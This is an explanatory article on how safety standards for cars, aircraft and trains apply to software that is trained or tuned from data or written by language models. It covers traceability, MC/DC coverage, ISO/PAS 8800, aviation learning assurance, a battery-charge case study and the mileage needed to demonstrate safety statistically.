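# Assuring safety-critical transport software that is generated or tuned from data

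## How vehicle control software is generated or tuned from data

Control software in a car, train or aircraft turns sensor readings into commands for the brakes, steering, engines or signals. Engineers traditionally wrote it line by line from a list of requirements. Increasingly, a training procedure fits a neural network to labelled pictures, an optimiser picks the threshold at which a brake comes on, or a language model drafts the source code. Such software is safety-critical because a wrong command can injure or kill, and transport authorities want evidence before they let it carry the public. That evidence is meant to provide *assurance*, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. How much assurance is possible depends a good deal on how the software was produced and which decisions people made themselves.

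The most ambitious product of this kind is the *automated driving system* (ADS). In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, uses the definition from the engineering society SAE International: an ADS is the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. It may do so only within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, speed and time of day for which its makers designed it. A robot taxi that works in one city, below 60 km/h, on days without snow has a narrow ODD. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for such systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Much safety-critical software is simpler than an ADS, but even a single braking function raises most of the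 same difficulties.

A hypothetical car has a camera behind its windscreen. Its software gives each object in the picture a score between 0 and 1 for "person in path", and the car brakes hard when a score passes a threshold. Somebody has to produce the code that computes the score, and a person or an automated process has to choose the threshold.

### Four ways to produce the software

The oldest way to produce vehicle control software is to code it by hand from requirements. People decide what the software should do and write the rules, and only the translation into machine instructions is automatic. Safety standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft assume this kind of work. It can achieve a lot where engineers control the surroundings. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at the French rail safety authority,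 notes that driverless metros have run since the 1980s in Kobe, Lille and elsewhere. The paper gives a one-step safety argument for such "classic" algorithms: if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the result will be the expected one. The simplicity of the metros' software depends on special equipment on both the train and the track.

No comparable set of rules exists for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. What engineers can do is write most of the braking function by hand and leave one number open. This is software with a *tuned parameter*. Suppose the open number is the threshold t. A low t catches more people, and it also makes the car brake for shadows and litter bins, which is dangerous for whoever is driving behind. The engineers replay recorded drives and let an optimiser search for the t with the lowest cost:

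C(t) = a × M(t) + b × F(t)

Here M(t) is the number of people the function misses at that threshold, F(t) is the number of needless emergency stops, and a and b are weights. The optimiser sets only t, after people have written the code, selected the recordings, and chosen the ratio of a to b. That ratio determines how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person, so it is a safety judgement, even if it is set in a tuning script that few people read.

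In a *learned component*, the procedure determines far more. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on its weights, often millions of them. People choose the network's layout, the example pictures, the labels and the measure of error, and the training procedure then sets every weight. Boucault and colleagues identify this as the difference from older software. Even if the designer's rules are complete and correctly coded, the output can still be wrong because it depends on parameter values that no designer set. Their main case is a driverless train that runs on ordinary track. Without the metro's special equipment, the train has to read the coloured signals beside the line as a human driver does, and the obvious tool is a network trained on pictures of signals. The railway then has to show that the learning went right, as well as that the rules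 are right.

The newest route is source code written by an AI system. A person writes a request, a language model generates the program text, and ideally another person reviews it. The result looks like hand-written code, so reviewers can read it line by line and run the usual tests on it, which they cannot usefully do with a million weights. But there is no engineer who chose each rule for a reason and can explain that reason. Little has been published on vehicle code written this way. ITF mentions generative AI only as a potential aid for speeding up the coding of an ADS's learning algorithms and for generating test scenarios. *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), from the trade associations of car-part suppliers (CLEPA) and car makers (OICA), discusses using AI to create software and automate tests. The car makers' expert told a UN working party that the existing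 vehicle regulations were still effective for this use. Car makers have an obvious interest in that answer, and coding tools have changed a great deal since May 2023.

One vehicle will usually contain several of these kinds at once. In the invented braking function, a learned network computes the score, an optimiser has tuned the threshold, and a hand-written line compares the two. An AI system may also have drafted the code that resizes the camera image. Official definitions do not always cover the whole mixture. A UN working group on AI in vehicles is preparing a reference document, and its April 2026 draft defines AI-based systems as "connectionist" systems (networks of simple connected units) trained with machine learning, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. That definition covers the score network but not the tuned threshold or the AI-drafted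 image code, which is ordinary source code once written. The wording may change, since later GlobalAutoRegs entries show that the group plans to submit a formal version for June 2027. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 standards document on AI in road vehicles, has a similar limit. The scope text in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* includes trained models aboard the vehicle and excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, so a coding assistant on a developer's computer seems to be excluded.

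### The learning lifecycle

Developers produce learned components in a fairly standard order. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) divide the process into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment, and insist that each stage must produce its own evidence.

For the braking function, data management begins with a developer driving camera cars through traffic and storing the footage. Some scenes are too rare or too dangerous to collect, such as a child running out between parked cars, so developers add altered or artificial pictures of them. People then label what the pictures show, such as a person in the path of the car, a person on the pavement, or a poster of a person. The labels define much of what the software should do, as a written specification does for hand-coded software. If the labellers skip people who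 are half hidden behind a van, developers will train the network to ignore such people. Developers also keep some labelled pictures out of training for use in later tests.

Aviation regulators have started to treat this stage as something to oversee. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects the evidence for an AI-based system to include controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data are representative. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency's first proposed rules on AI cover systems built by supervised and unsupervised learning. They prepare the industry for two levels of use: AI that assists a human and AI that works in collaboration with one. The framework is a draft for future products, and a second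 proposal, planned for 2026, is to adapt it to the separate branches of aviation.

In the next step, model learning, the engineer picks a type of model and a *loss function*, a formula that turns each wrong answer into a penalty. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains a person in the path, a common choice is a penalty of −ln(s) if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − s) if it is no, where s is the network's score. When there is a person in the path, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The training procedure computes the average penalty over a batch of pictures, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this batch after batch, many thousands of times. With deep networks, training is not guaranteed to find the best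 possible weights. Boucault and colleagues note that the procedure may reach only a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.

During training, engineers repeatedly check the model against a held-back part of the training data and adjust settings such as the size of each training step. They call this "validation", but Ashmore and colleagues warn that in software engineering the word means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. In machine learning, the developers do the checks themselves, to calibrate the model. A safety assessor who reads "validated model" in a report should ask which kind of validation was done.

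Verification checks how well the finished model performs on pictures that were not used in training. Suppose the test set for the invented braking function contains 1,000 adults and 100 children, all of them in the path of the car. The function fails to brake for 20 of the adults and 5 of the children. Its *miss rate*, the share of people actually present whom it fails to detect, is 2% for adults, 5% for children, and 25 in 1,100, or about 2.3%, for everyone together. Developers need a requirement set beforehand to judge whether these rates are good enough, and it must specify whether the limit applies to all pedestrians together or to each group. This function would meet a 3% limit for all pedestrians together but not for children separately. When a model fails, the developers collect more data or train it again. Ashmore and colleagues also include mathematical proof as a verification method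 alongside testing. The French rail authors think a formal demonstration of accuracy is hard to envisage with present methods, and they assume that any safety case will rest partly on statistics.

In deployment, engineers integrate the verified model with the conventional software around it, monitor its performance, and update it when necessary. They can also feed new footage from the road into the first stage and repeat the lifecycle.

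### Perception, planning and control

Driving software turns camera pixels into brake pressure, and engineers usually describe this process in three steps. *Perception* works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed. *Control* turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps the vehicle stable while it carries them out. Choosing a destination falls outside these steps; SAE counts it as a strategic function, separate from the driving itself.

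In a *modular* design, each step is a separate piece of software with a defined output. Perception might output a list of boxes, each with a type, position and speed, which planning then uses. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers build this way because they can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the others. A learned perception module often feeds a hand-written planner.

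Boucault and colleagues give the example of a train whose camera feeds a learned component that reports one of six things ahead: no obstacle, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock, or smoke. Fixed rules then make the train stop in an emergency for a human, animal, tree or rock, and speed up to the permitted maximum for smoke, to get clear of a possible fire. If the component mistakes a person for a tree, the train still brakes, but if it mistakes a person for smoke, the train accelerates towards them. Overall accuracy across the six labels does not distinguish between these errors, so Boucault and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess the learned component without the system around it.

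Modular designs also have a characteristic weakness in how the modules fit together. Developers may train a perception module to do well on a detection measure that has little to do with good driving, or build a prediction module whose forecasts the planner cannot use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, presents *end-to-end* driving as the response to this problem. Developers train the parts together, so that an error in the final driving behaviour adjusts the weights in every part, back to the camera input. The most direct version has no intermediate steps to inspect. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO and two universities, cites CIL, a design that imitates recorded driving and maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command to a driving action.

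As the survey notes, "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. Many systems given that name keep considerable internal structure and differ from modular ones mainly in being trained jointly. Some also learn side tasks, such as detecting objects or estimating depth, partly to make the system easier to interpret. The difference between modular and end-to-end designs matters greatly to an assessor. The modular version of the braking function produces a score for each person, so a tester can count the misses. A design like CIL produces no such score, so the tester has to infer from the car's braking whether the system registered the child. Side tasks provide an output to inspect, but a correct box around a pedestrian does not prove that the braking command depended on it.

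### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A *frozen* model is trained before the vehicle enters service, and its weights stay fixed until the developer installs an update, although the fleet may send footage back to the developer in the meantime. A *continuously learning* model adjusts its weights while the vehicle operates. This difference matters for approval because an authority's tests of one set of weights provide little evidence about another.

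The sources disagree on whether AI software in vehicles keeps changing after certification. ITF calls the AI code in automated vehicles "neither stable nor fixed" and warns that it may substantially rewrite itself, so that the certificate no longer describes the vehicle. According to a UN paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated automotive safety systems are not trained incrementally in the field. A retrained model is a new version, which needs fresh verification, validation and assessment, then a controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. The UN paper is the better guide to regulated practice. The ITF report came out of a January 2023 roundtable and describes what is technically possible, while the UN account fits a position that regulators and manufacturers have shared for some years. At a session recorded in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022),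 the car makers' expert already agreed that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs its own approval.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification, but it is hard to know in advance which changes to a neural network are significant. In rail, Boucault and colleagues want investigators to be able to reproduce what a learned component did in an accident, which requires a recording of its inputs and the component in the same state as at the time of the accident. They list as an open question whether freezing the model before service is necessary and sufficient.

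Even when a network is frozen after training, a later update can do harm. Suppose the developer of the braking function adds several thousand pictures of children and trains the network again. The new version may miss two children in a hundred where the old one missed five, but it may also miss more adults, because training can change any of the weights. The developer would discover this only by running the whole test again.

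## What safety standards ask of software, and what learned software can supply

The safety standards for cars, aircraft and trains rely heavily on records that link lines of code to requirements, and requirements to tests. When a programmer changes one line of hand-written braking code, an assessor can follow these links to see what the change affects. An assessor can't do this when a network is retrained, because nothing links a particular weight to a particular requirement. The developers of a learned component therefore have to offer a substitute for these links.

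### The evidence behind hand-written software

The standards differ between sectors, but under all of them engineers first work out how much harm a failure could do, then give the function an *integrity level*. A higher level requires stricter methods, more independent checking and more evidence.

| Sector | Software standard | Levels, lowest to highest | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|---|
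| Cars | ISO 26262 | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability of the hazard |
| Aircraft | DO-178C | E to A | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard |
| Rail | EN 50128 and its 2023 successor, EN 50716 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | The rate of dangerous failures that the railway can tolerate |

Car engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM (quality management) where ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Engineers rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, with survival uncertain), exposure from E1 to E4 according to how probable the driving situation is, and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult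 or impossible to control). If none of the ratings is zero, the table that converts them into a level is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

If the hypothetical braking function stops the car abruptly for a shadow on a fast road, it could kill someone in the car behind (S3). The car is often in traffic (E4), and drivers who keep their distance can normally avoid the crash (C2). These ratings add up to 9, so the function needs ASIL C.

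The developers then break the safety goal down into requirements. "The car shall not brake hard without cause" becomes, several steps later, "The software shall command full braking only if the score exceeds t and the speed exceeds 5 km/h." A programmer writes code for that requirement, a colleague reviews the code against it, and a tester writes tests from it. Documents link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to its requirement. With this *traceability*, developers can show that they have implemented and tested every requirement, and that all the code is there to meet a requirement. In aviation this documentation is the foundation of certification, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, and engineers must also show how the software copes with equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded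 sensor data.

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. The strictest common form is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). The braking requirement above joins two conditions with "and". Suppose the programmer typed "or" by mistake.

| Score above t? | Speed above 5 km/h? | Correct code ("and") | Faulty code ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | brakes | brakes |
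| no | yes | does not brake | brakes |
| yes | no | does not brake | brakes |
| no | no | does not brake | does not brake |

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every instruction at least once, and the yes/yes case alone does that. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out both true and false, which yes/yes and no/no achieve. The faulty code passes both tests. MC/DC requires the tester to show that each condition changes the outcome while the other stays the same. Comparing yes/yes with no/yes shows this for the score, and comparing yes/yes with yes/no shows it for the speed. The faulty code fails two of these three tests. A decision with ten such conditions needs only 11 tests, although the conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

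DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B, and adds MC/DC at level A. ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC at ASIL D. Under both standards, tests should be derived from the requirements, and coverage is then measured as a check. If no test reaches a line of code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### What coverage measures in a neural network

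The program that runs a neural network is short. For each neuron, the basic unit of the network, it multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds up the products. In a common design, it passes on the sum if the sum is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The programmer writes this rule once, in a loop that runs for every neuron. Almost any picture gives some neurons positive sums and others negative ones, so a single picture executes every statement and takes both branches of the decision. Since the decision has only one condition, this also achieves MC/DC.

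A test that runs a neural network on a single picture of an empty car park can achieve 100% code coverage. Coverage would still be 100% if the tester replaced the trained weights with random numbers, leaving a network that recognises nothing. Coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercise, but whether the car brakes for a child depends mostly on the weights, which the program reads in as data.

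Coverage still has one use here, which is to help check the network's calculation. Boucault and colleagues separate errors specific to learning from calculation errors due to hardware or programming language, which can affect any software. Ordinary tests of the network's program can catch some mistakes in the calculation, such as a loop that stops one neuron too early.

Testers could try to repair the measure by treating each neuron as a condition that is on or off. A network with just 300 such neurons has 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, although many may never occur. In hand-written code, MC/DC avoids testing every combination because a handful of tests can isolate each condition. It works there because the requirement states what should happen when the score is high and the speed is low. No requirement states when a particular neuron should be on, so a tester could switch every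 neuron on and off and still not know whether the network had given the right answers.

### The argument from specification

These difficulties suggest a general argument that learned software can never meet the standards, however well it performs. The argument is that assurance needs a complete specification of what the software should do, and that every element of the software must trace to a requirement in it. On this argument, nobody can assure a learned pedestrian detector, because "recognise a pedestrian" has no complete specification and the detector's individual weights don't trace to requirements.

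Requiring a complete specification makes sense for a driverless metro, whose operator controls the track and can hope to write a complete set of rules. Nobody can write such a set for the open road, and this was true before cars contained neural networks. A radar-based automatic brake with hand-written software also meets objects that its designers did not foresee. The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which treats gaps in the specification as a source of hazards that developers must look for and reduce. Assurance, in the sense of justified confidence in *acceptable* safety, is therefore possible even with an incomplete specification.

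Safety assurance still requires a specification when the software is learned. Developers of the braking function could write, "In daylight, at up to 60 km/h, the function shall detect at least 99% of people within 40 metres who are more than half visible." Testers can check that. Boucault and colleagues want something similar for trains: a demonstrated level of accuracy for a stated area of use, which might specify the maximum speed, the light and the weather, and a guarantee that the train stays within it. But this kind of requirement is weaker than an older one such as "Brake if the score exceeds t", which covers every case, so a single counterexample proves the code wrong. The 99% requirement allows some misses without specifying which people the car may miss. It also makes much of the evidence statistical, which raises the question of how many tests are enough.

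The case for calling traceability indispensable is stronger, because it protects against behaviour that nobody intended. Defenders of learned software can reply that safety software has always contained numbers fitted to data. Engineers calibrate engine and brake controllers for each model of car, and assessors accept the results. They can accept a number like the tuned threshold t because it traces to the braking requirement and its effect is easy to bound. Raising t can remove braking commands but never add one. If the engineers allow any value between 0.6 and 0.8, two tests on those recordings cover the whole range. The test at 0.8 gives the worst case for missed people, and the test at 0.6 gives the worst case for needless stops.

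This is not true of a weight in a deep network. Increasing it slightly may raise the score for one child and lower it for another, and these effects may reverse once the other weights have changed. The reply therefore applies to tuned parameters but not to learned components, although both consist of numbers fitted to data.

Developers cannot specify precisely what it means to "recognise a pedestrian", but some learned components estimate a quantity that has an exact physical definition, such as the charge left in a battery. For these, developers can define the right answer precisely and measure it in a laboratory, although the learned weights still cannot be traced to requirements.

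The argument shows that a deep network cannot comply with the older software standards in the way that hand-written code does, since the backward links stop at the edge of the network and structural coverage loses its meaning. Aviation's own standards committee reached much the same view in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of why developers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. But the argument proves less than it sets out to prove, because it leaves open whether other evidence can do the same job. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, concludes that government guidance has made real progress but cannot meet the demands of safety-critical systems on its own. The committee wants new standards, regulations and test methods, some common to all sectors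 and some specific to each.

### What the newer car standards put in place of traceability

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A detector that misses a child at dusk may have no broken part and no bug in its code. ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers this case. It concerns *functional insufficiencies*, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause harm without a malfunction. Developers look for the *triggering conditions* that expose an insufficiency, such as low sun or an unusual coat, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

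Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that developers can use for that judgement. One, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Boucault and colleagues point out that European railway law has a similar rule that a new or modified subsystem must not lower the safety of the railway as a whole. Another principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Developers derive a measurable target for each class of scenario from the chosen principle, such as a maximum miss rate for children who step out between parked cars. An assessor can then trace a hazard to its triggering condition, to a target, and to the test results. This chain is similar to the older one, except that it ends in measured performance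 and does not extend to the internal workings of the network.

Abbaspour and colleagues also show how a dangerous component can escape the older ISO 26262 analysis. In their example, a driver-assistance feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that a learned perception component judges suitable. If the component wrongly accepts a road, drivers may let go where they need to steer. Under ISO 26262, they rate this unintended activation as QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, and a QM rating often exempts a component from rigorous safety work. Under ISO 21448, they rate the same event S2 and C2, meaning a severe injury that drivers can normally avert. That rating obliges the developers to assess the remaining risk, and the example ends with a new requirement for diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its permitted area. The example illustrates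 a method, and Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the car-chip supplier Qualcomm, assume rather than measure that the risk exceeds the acceptable limit. Their point about classification doesn't depend on a measurement, because a low integrity level concerns the harm from malfunctions, and a network can cause harm while working exactly as its developers built it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full ISO standard. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain which parts of a system it covers and which stay under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, meaning the trained network with its weights. ISO 26262 still covers the vehicle function as a whole and all its conventional parts, including any that prepare data for the network.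 In the braking function, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that computes the score, while ISO 26262 would still cover the code that resizes the picture and the line that compares the score with t.

Engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system as they would to any other part. If the AI system cannot meet them, perhaps because suitable data are hard to find, the engineers change the surrounding design. They can narrow the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor, or build in redundancy. This loop is an important difference from hand-written code, where a programmer can usually satisfy a clear requirement.

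Skoglund and colleagues want developers to supplement traditional tests with ones designed for AI. Some disturb the network's inputs and measure how much its output changes. Others use the network's gradients, the quantities that guide training, to search for inputs on which it is likely to fail. Statistical tests estimate quantities such as the miss rate, with a confidence interval. Developers can also train the network on different portions of the data and compare the results. Each method can expose weaknesses, but a network that passes them all may still have weaknesses that none of them covers.

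### Aviation's learning assurance, and where the documents stand

Aviation took up this problem early, when EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing neural networks for aircraft, worked together on two projects that ended in 2020 and 2021. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), which reproduces the partners' press release, names their main result as a "W-shaped" development process. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that runs down from requirements to code, then up through increasingly large tests. The W adds a second dip for learning. Developers specify and collect the data, train the model and verify it, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. The second verification matters because a network may behave differently once engineers compress it to fit a small onboard computer. The press release describes the process as opening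 a path to certification, a claim in which Daedalean had a commercial interest.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are turning such ideas into a standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft to US regulators in August 2025, contrasts conventional source code, which traces to functional requirements, with the detailed design that a machine produces in training, which does not. The draft therefore ends the trace at the *machine learning constituent*, a bounded package of one or more models and the data processing they need, which the assessor treats as a single entity. Requirements for performance and data quality pass from the system to this package. Inside it, evidence about the learning process replaces links to individual lines of code.

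The committee accepts that this evidence is weaker and limits what developers may use it for. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only up to level C, the level for failures with "major" effects. Developers must first analyse how dangerous a failure of the function would be, and they cannot use the document if the result is level B or A. The first edition therefore does not cover learned components whose failure could bring down an aircraft. It also excludes human factors and information security.

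Within that scope, the presentation treats machine-learning software as safe if it meets set performance thresholds. This works only if the developers choose the right thresholds, since a single limit on the miss rate for all pedestrians can hide a high rate among children.

The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, now lists ED-324 on its page as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group does not expect its study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, before June 2027.

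EASA's own technical guidance is further along. EASA justifies it by arguing that requirements engineers pass down from the aircraft to its parts may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, which is close to the specification argument. The 283-page second issue of its concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, appeared in March 2024 and covers AI that assists people and AI that cooperates with them. A proposed third issue followed in June 2026. According to EASA's announcement opening the draft for comment, it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and a third level for systems that act with little or no human intervention.

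The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is still writing the rules. The terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on the second issue of the concept paper, so they exclude the third level for now. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September 2026 it had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A developer who wants to certify a learned component for an aircraft today therefore has detailed guidance and two drafts to work from, but no finished standard.

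For rail, Boucault and colleagues mostly raise questions. They ask how a railway can show that its training pictures represent the line on which the train will run, whether it is necessary to prove that training found the best possible weights, and whether a railway should review the certification at intervals, since a new type of signal lamp or a differently tinted windscreen can make a correct model less accurate. They expect the certification question to be answered at the level of the whole train or the whole line, because European railway law authorises vehicles and fixed installations and has no separate authorisation for a component that learns.

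### A worked case: estimating the charge in a battery

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a learned component that estimates the *state of charge* of an electric car's battery, the percentage of its capacity that remains. A conventional estimator counts the charge flowing in and out and uses models of the battery's chemistry. The learned one uses a neural network to calculate the percentage from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may go on charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, enter thermal runaway, a self-sustaining reaction.

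Their design puts a *runtime monitor* beside the network, a separate, simpler mechanism that checks the network in operation and triggers a safe response. The monitor contains no AI. It reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's output when the battery approaches a dangerous state. Engineers can then assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor and verify it by traditional methods, which makes it a natural boundary between the two standards. Skoglund and colleagues require that the monitor be able to intervene for every way the network can fail. If it cannot, some of the safety requirements stay with the network.

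They then tested how faulty inputs affect a network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of one type of battery cell. The computer scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as 64 bits. In each run, they fed the network recorded data with one bit of one input held at 0 or at 1 for a whole discharge, and compared its estimates with those it had made from the undamaged data.

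Some faults changed the estimates a great deal. Voltage faults changed them most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. When the team held digits at 0, the temperature readings changed more than the voltage or current readings, but the temperature faults still changed the estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature less weight, which engineers could not have learned from the inputs alone. The effect also depended on the state of the battery. One voltage fault had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so a short test on a full battery would have missed it.

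A monitor that only checks whether every input lies between 0 and 1 would miss some stuck digits. If the eleventh digit sticks at 1, a stored reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which the check would reject. If the third digit sticks at 0, the same reading becomes practically zero, which passes. To detect that fault, the monitor must compare the reading with something else, such as a second sensor or the value from a moment earlier. The proposed monitor also relies on voltage, the input whose faults mislead the network most. If the monitor and the network read voltage from the same broken sensor, both may be wrong at the same moment.

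The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to common faults and how an assessor could measure that sensitivity, but it does not establish that the battery is safe. A complete assurance case would need to compare the network's estimates with the true charge and set a limit for acceptable error. The team set no limit and compared the estimates only with the network's own earlier ones. The case would also need data from charging, when the worst hazard arises. The team used data from discharging, although they consider the results illustrative for charging too. They left the evaluation of the monitor itself, which the case would also need, for later work.

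A battery is also a favourable example because voltage and temperature give a simple mechanism a fairly direct sign of danger. In the braking function, a monitor could prevent some needless braking by requiring a radar to confirm that something is there. It would have much more trouble detecting a child the network had missed, because a simple mechanism that could do so reliably would make the network unnecessary. By Skoglund and colleagues' own condition, a good part of the safety requirement would therefore stay with the network.

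### Source code written by an AI system

Reviewers can link each part of AI-written source code to a requirement and measure its test coverage, as they do with hand-written code. However, nobody has shown that the language models that write such code are reliable.

The standards have long had rules for software that helps to make other software. In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs *qualification*, which is evidence that developers can rely on it for a stated purpose. DO-330 sets out what that evidence must be. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. It needs more evidence if it could put an error into the aircraft's software, as a code generator could, than if it could only fail to find one, as a test tool could. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-5, the least demanding, to TQL-1, which applies to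 a tool that generates level A code without a later check. At TQL-1, the tool's developers must produce much the same evidence for the tool as DO-178C requires for level A software, including requirements, traceability and structural coverage.

A language model cannot supply this, because it is itself a learned component with billions of weights, and every objection to the pedestrian detector also applies to it. The remaining option is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it produces. EASA's September 2026 paper applies this principle to AI tools in aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification if people check its output fully and independently. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Other sectors take a similar approach. Under ISO 26262, the assessment of a tool depends on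 whether it could introduce or fail to detect an error and how likely the developers are to notice. EN 50128 puts tools whose output ends up in the running software into its strictest class.

A language model's lack of qualification as a tool is not a reason to reject the code it writes. Human programmers also make mistakes, and DO-330 does not qualify them. The standards manage those mistakes through reviews and tests, which can also catch a language model's mistakes if done independently of the model.

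That proviso is easy to break. Suppose a developer asks a language model for the two-condition braking code, and the model writes "or" where the requirement has "and". The developer then asks the same model for tests that achieve MC/DC. If the model derives the expected results from the code, it will record braking as the correct outcome in the no/yes and yes/no cases. Every test will pass, and the coverage report will show 100%. A tester who worked from the requirement alone would have found the mistake with the second test. A different language model might also find it, but models trained on similar public code may make the same mistakes, so using a second model is weaker evidence of independence than it appears.

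Language models also put traceability at risk. When people write code from detailed requirements, the links between the two record how the work was done. A language model can produce the code first and plausible links afterwards. Those links may still be right, but a reviewer has to check each one. A model can also produce different code from the same request, so developers have to store and control the code itself and verify any regenerated version as new code. Verification accounts for much of the cost of high-integrity software, so a coding assistant may save a lot of typing but little of the total effort, unless the developer cuts back on checks and so relies on an unqualified tool.

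AI is also starting to help produce the evidence. AVweb reported that Xcert AI, a system that assists engineers with certification and compliance work, was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. EASA's principle covers such tools too. A wrong link in a traceability record cannot crash an aircraft by itself, but it can hide a requirement that nobody implemented, and the people who could have noticed may be relying on the same tool.

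## How much driving it takes to show that a system is safe

Developers who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements can instead put the system on the road and count its failures. If a robot taxi drives far enough and hurts few enough people, how its software was developed may no longer matter. The distance needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean record is unlikely if p is large, so it counts as evidence that p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

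(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is called the *rule of three*. After 300 such trials, for example, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 100.

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which matches the report's figure for how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

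The rule of three assumes that the fleet has no fatal crashes. If it has one, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the required distance grows to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther to produce that many deaths. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries, since real fleets would have some of both.

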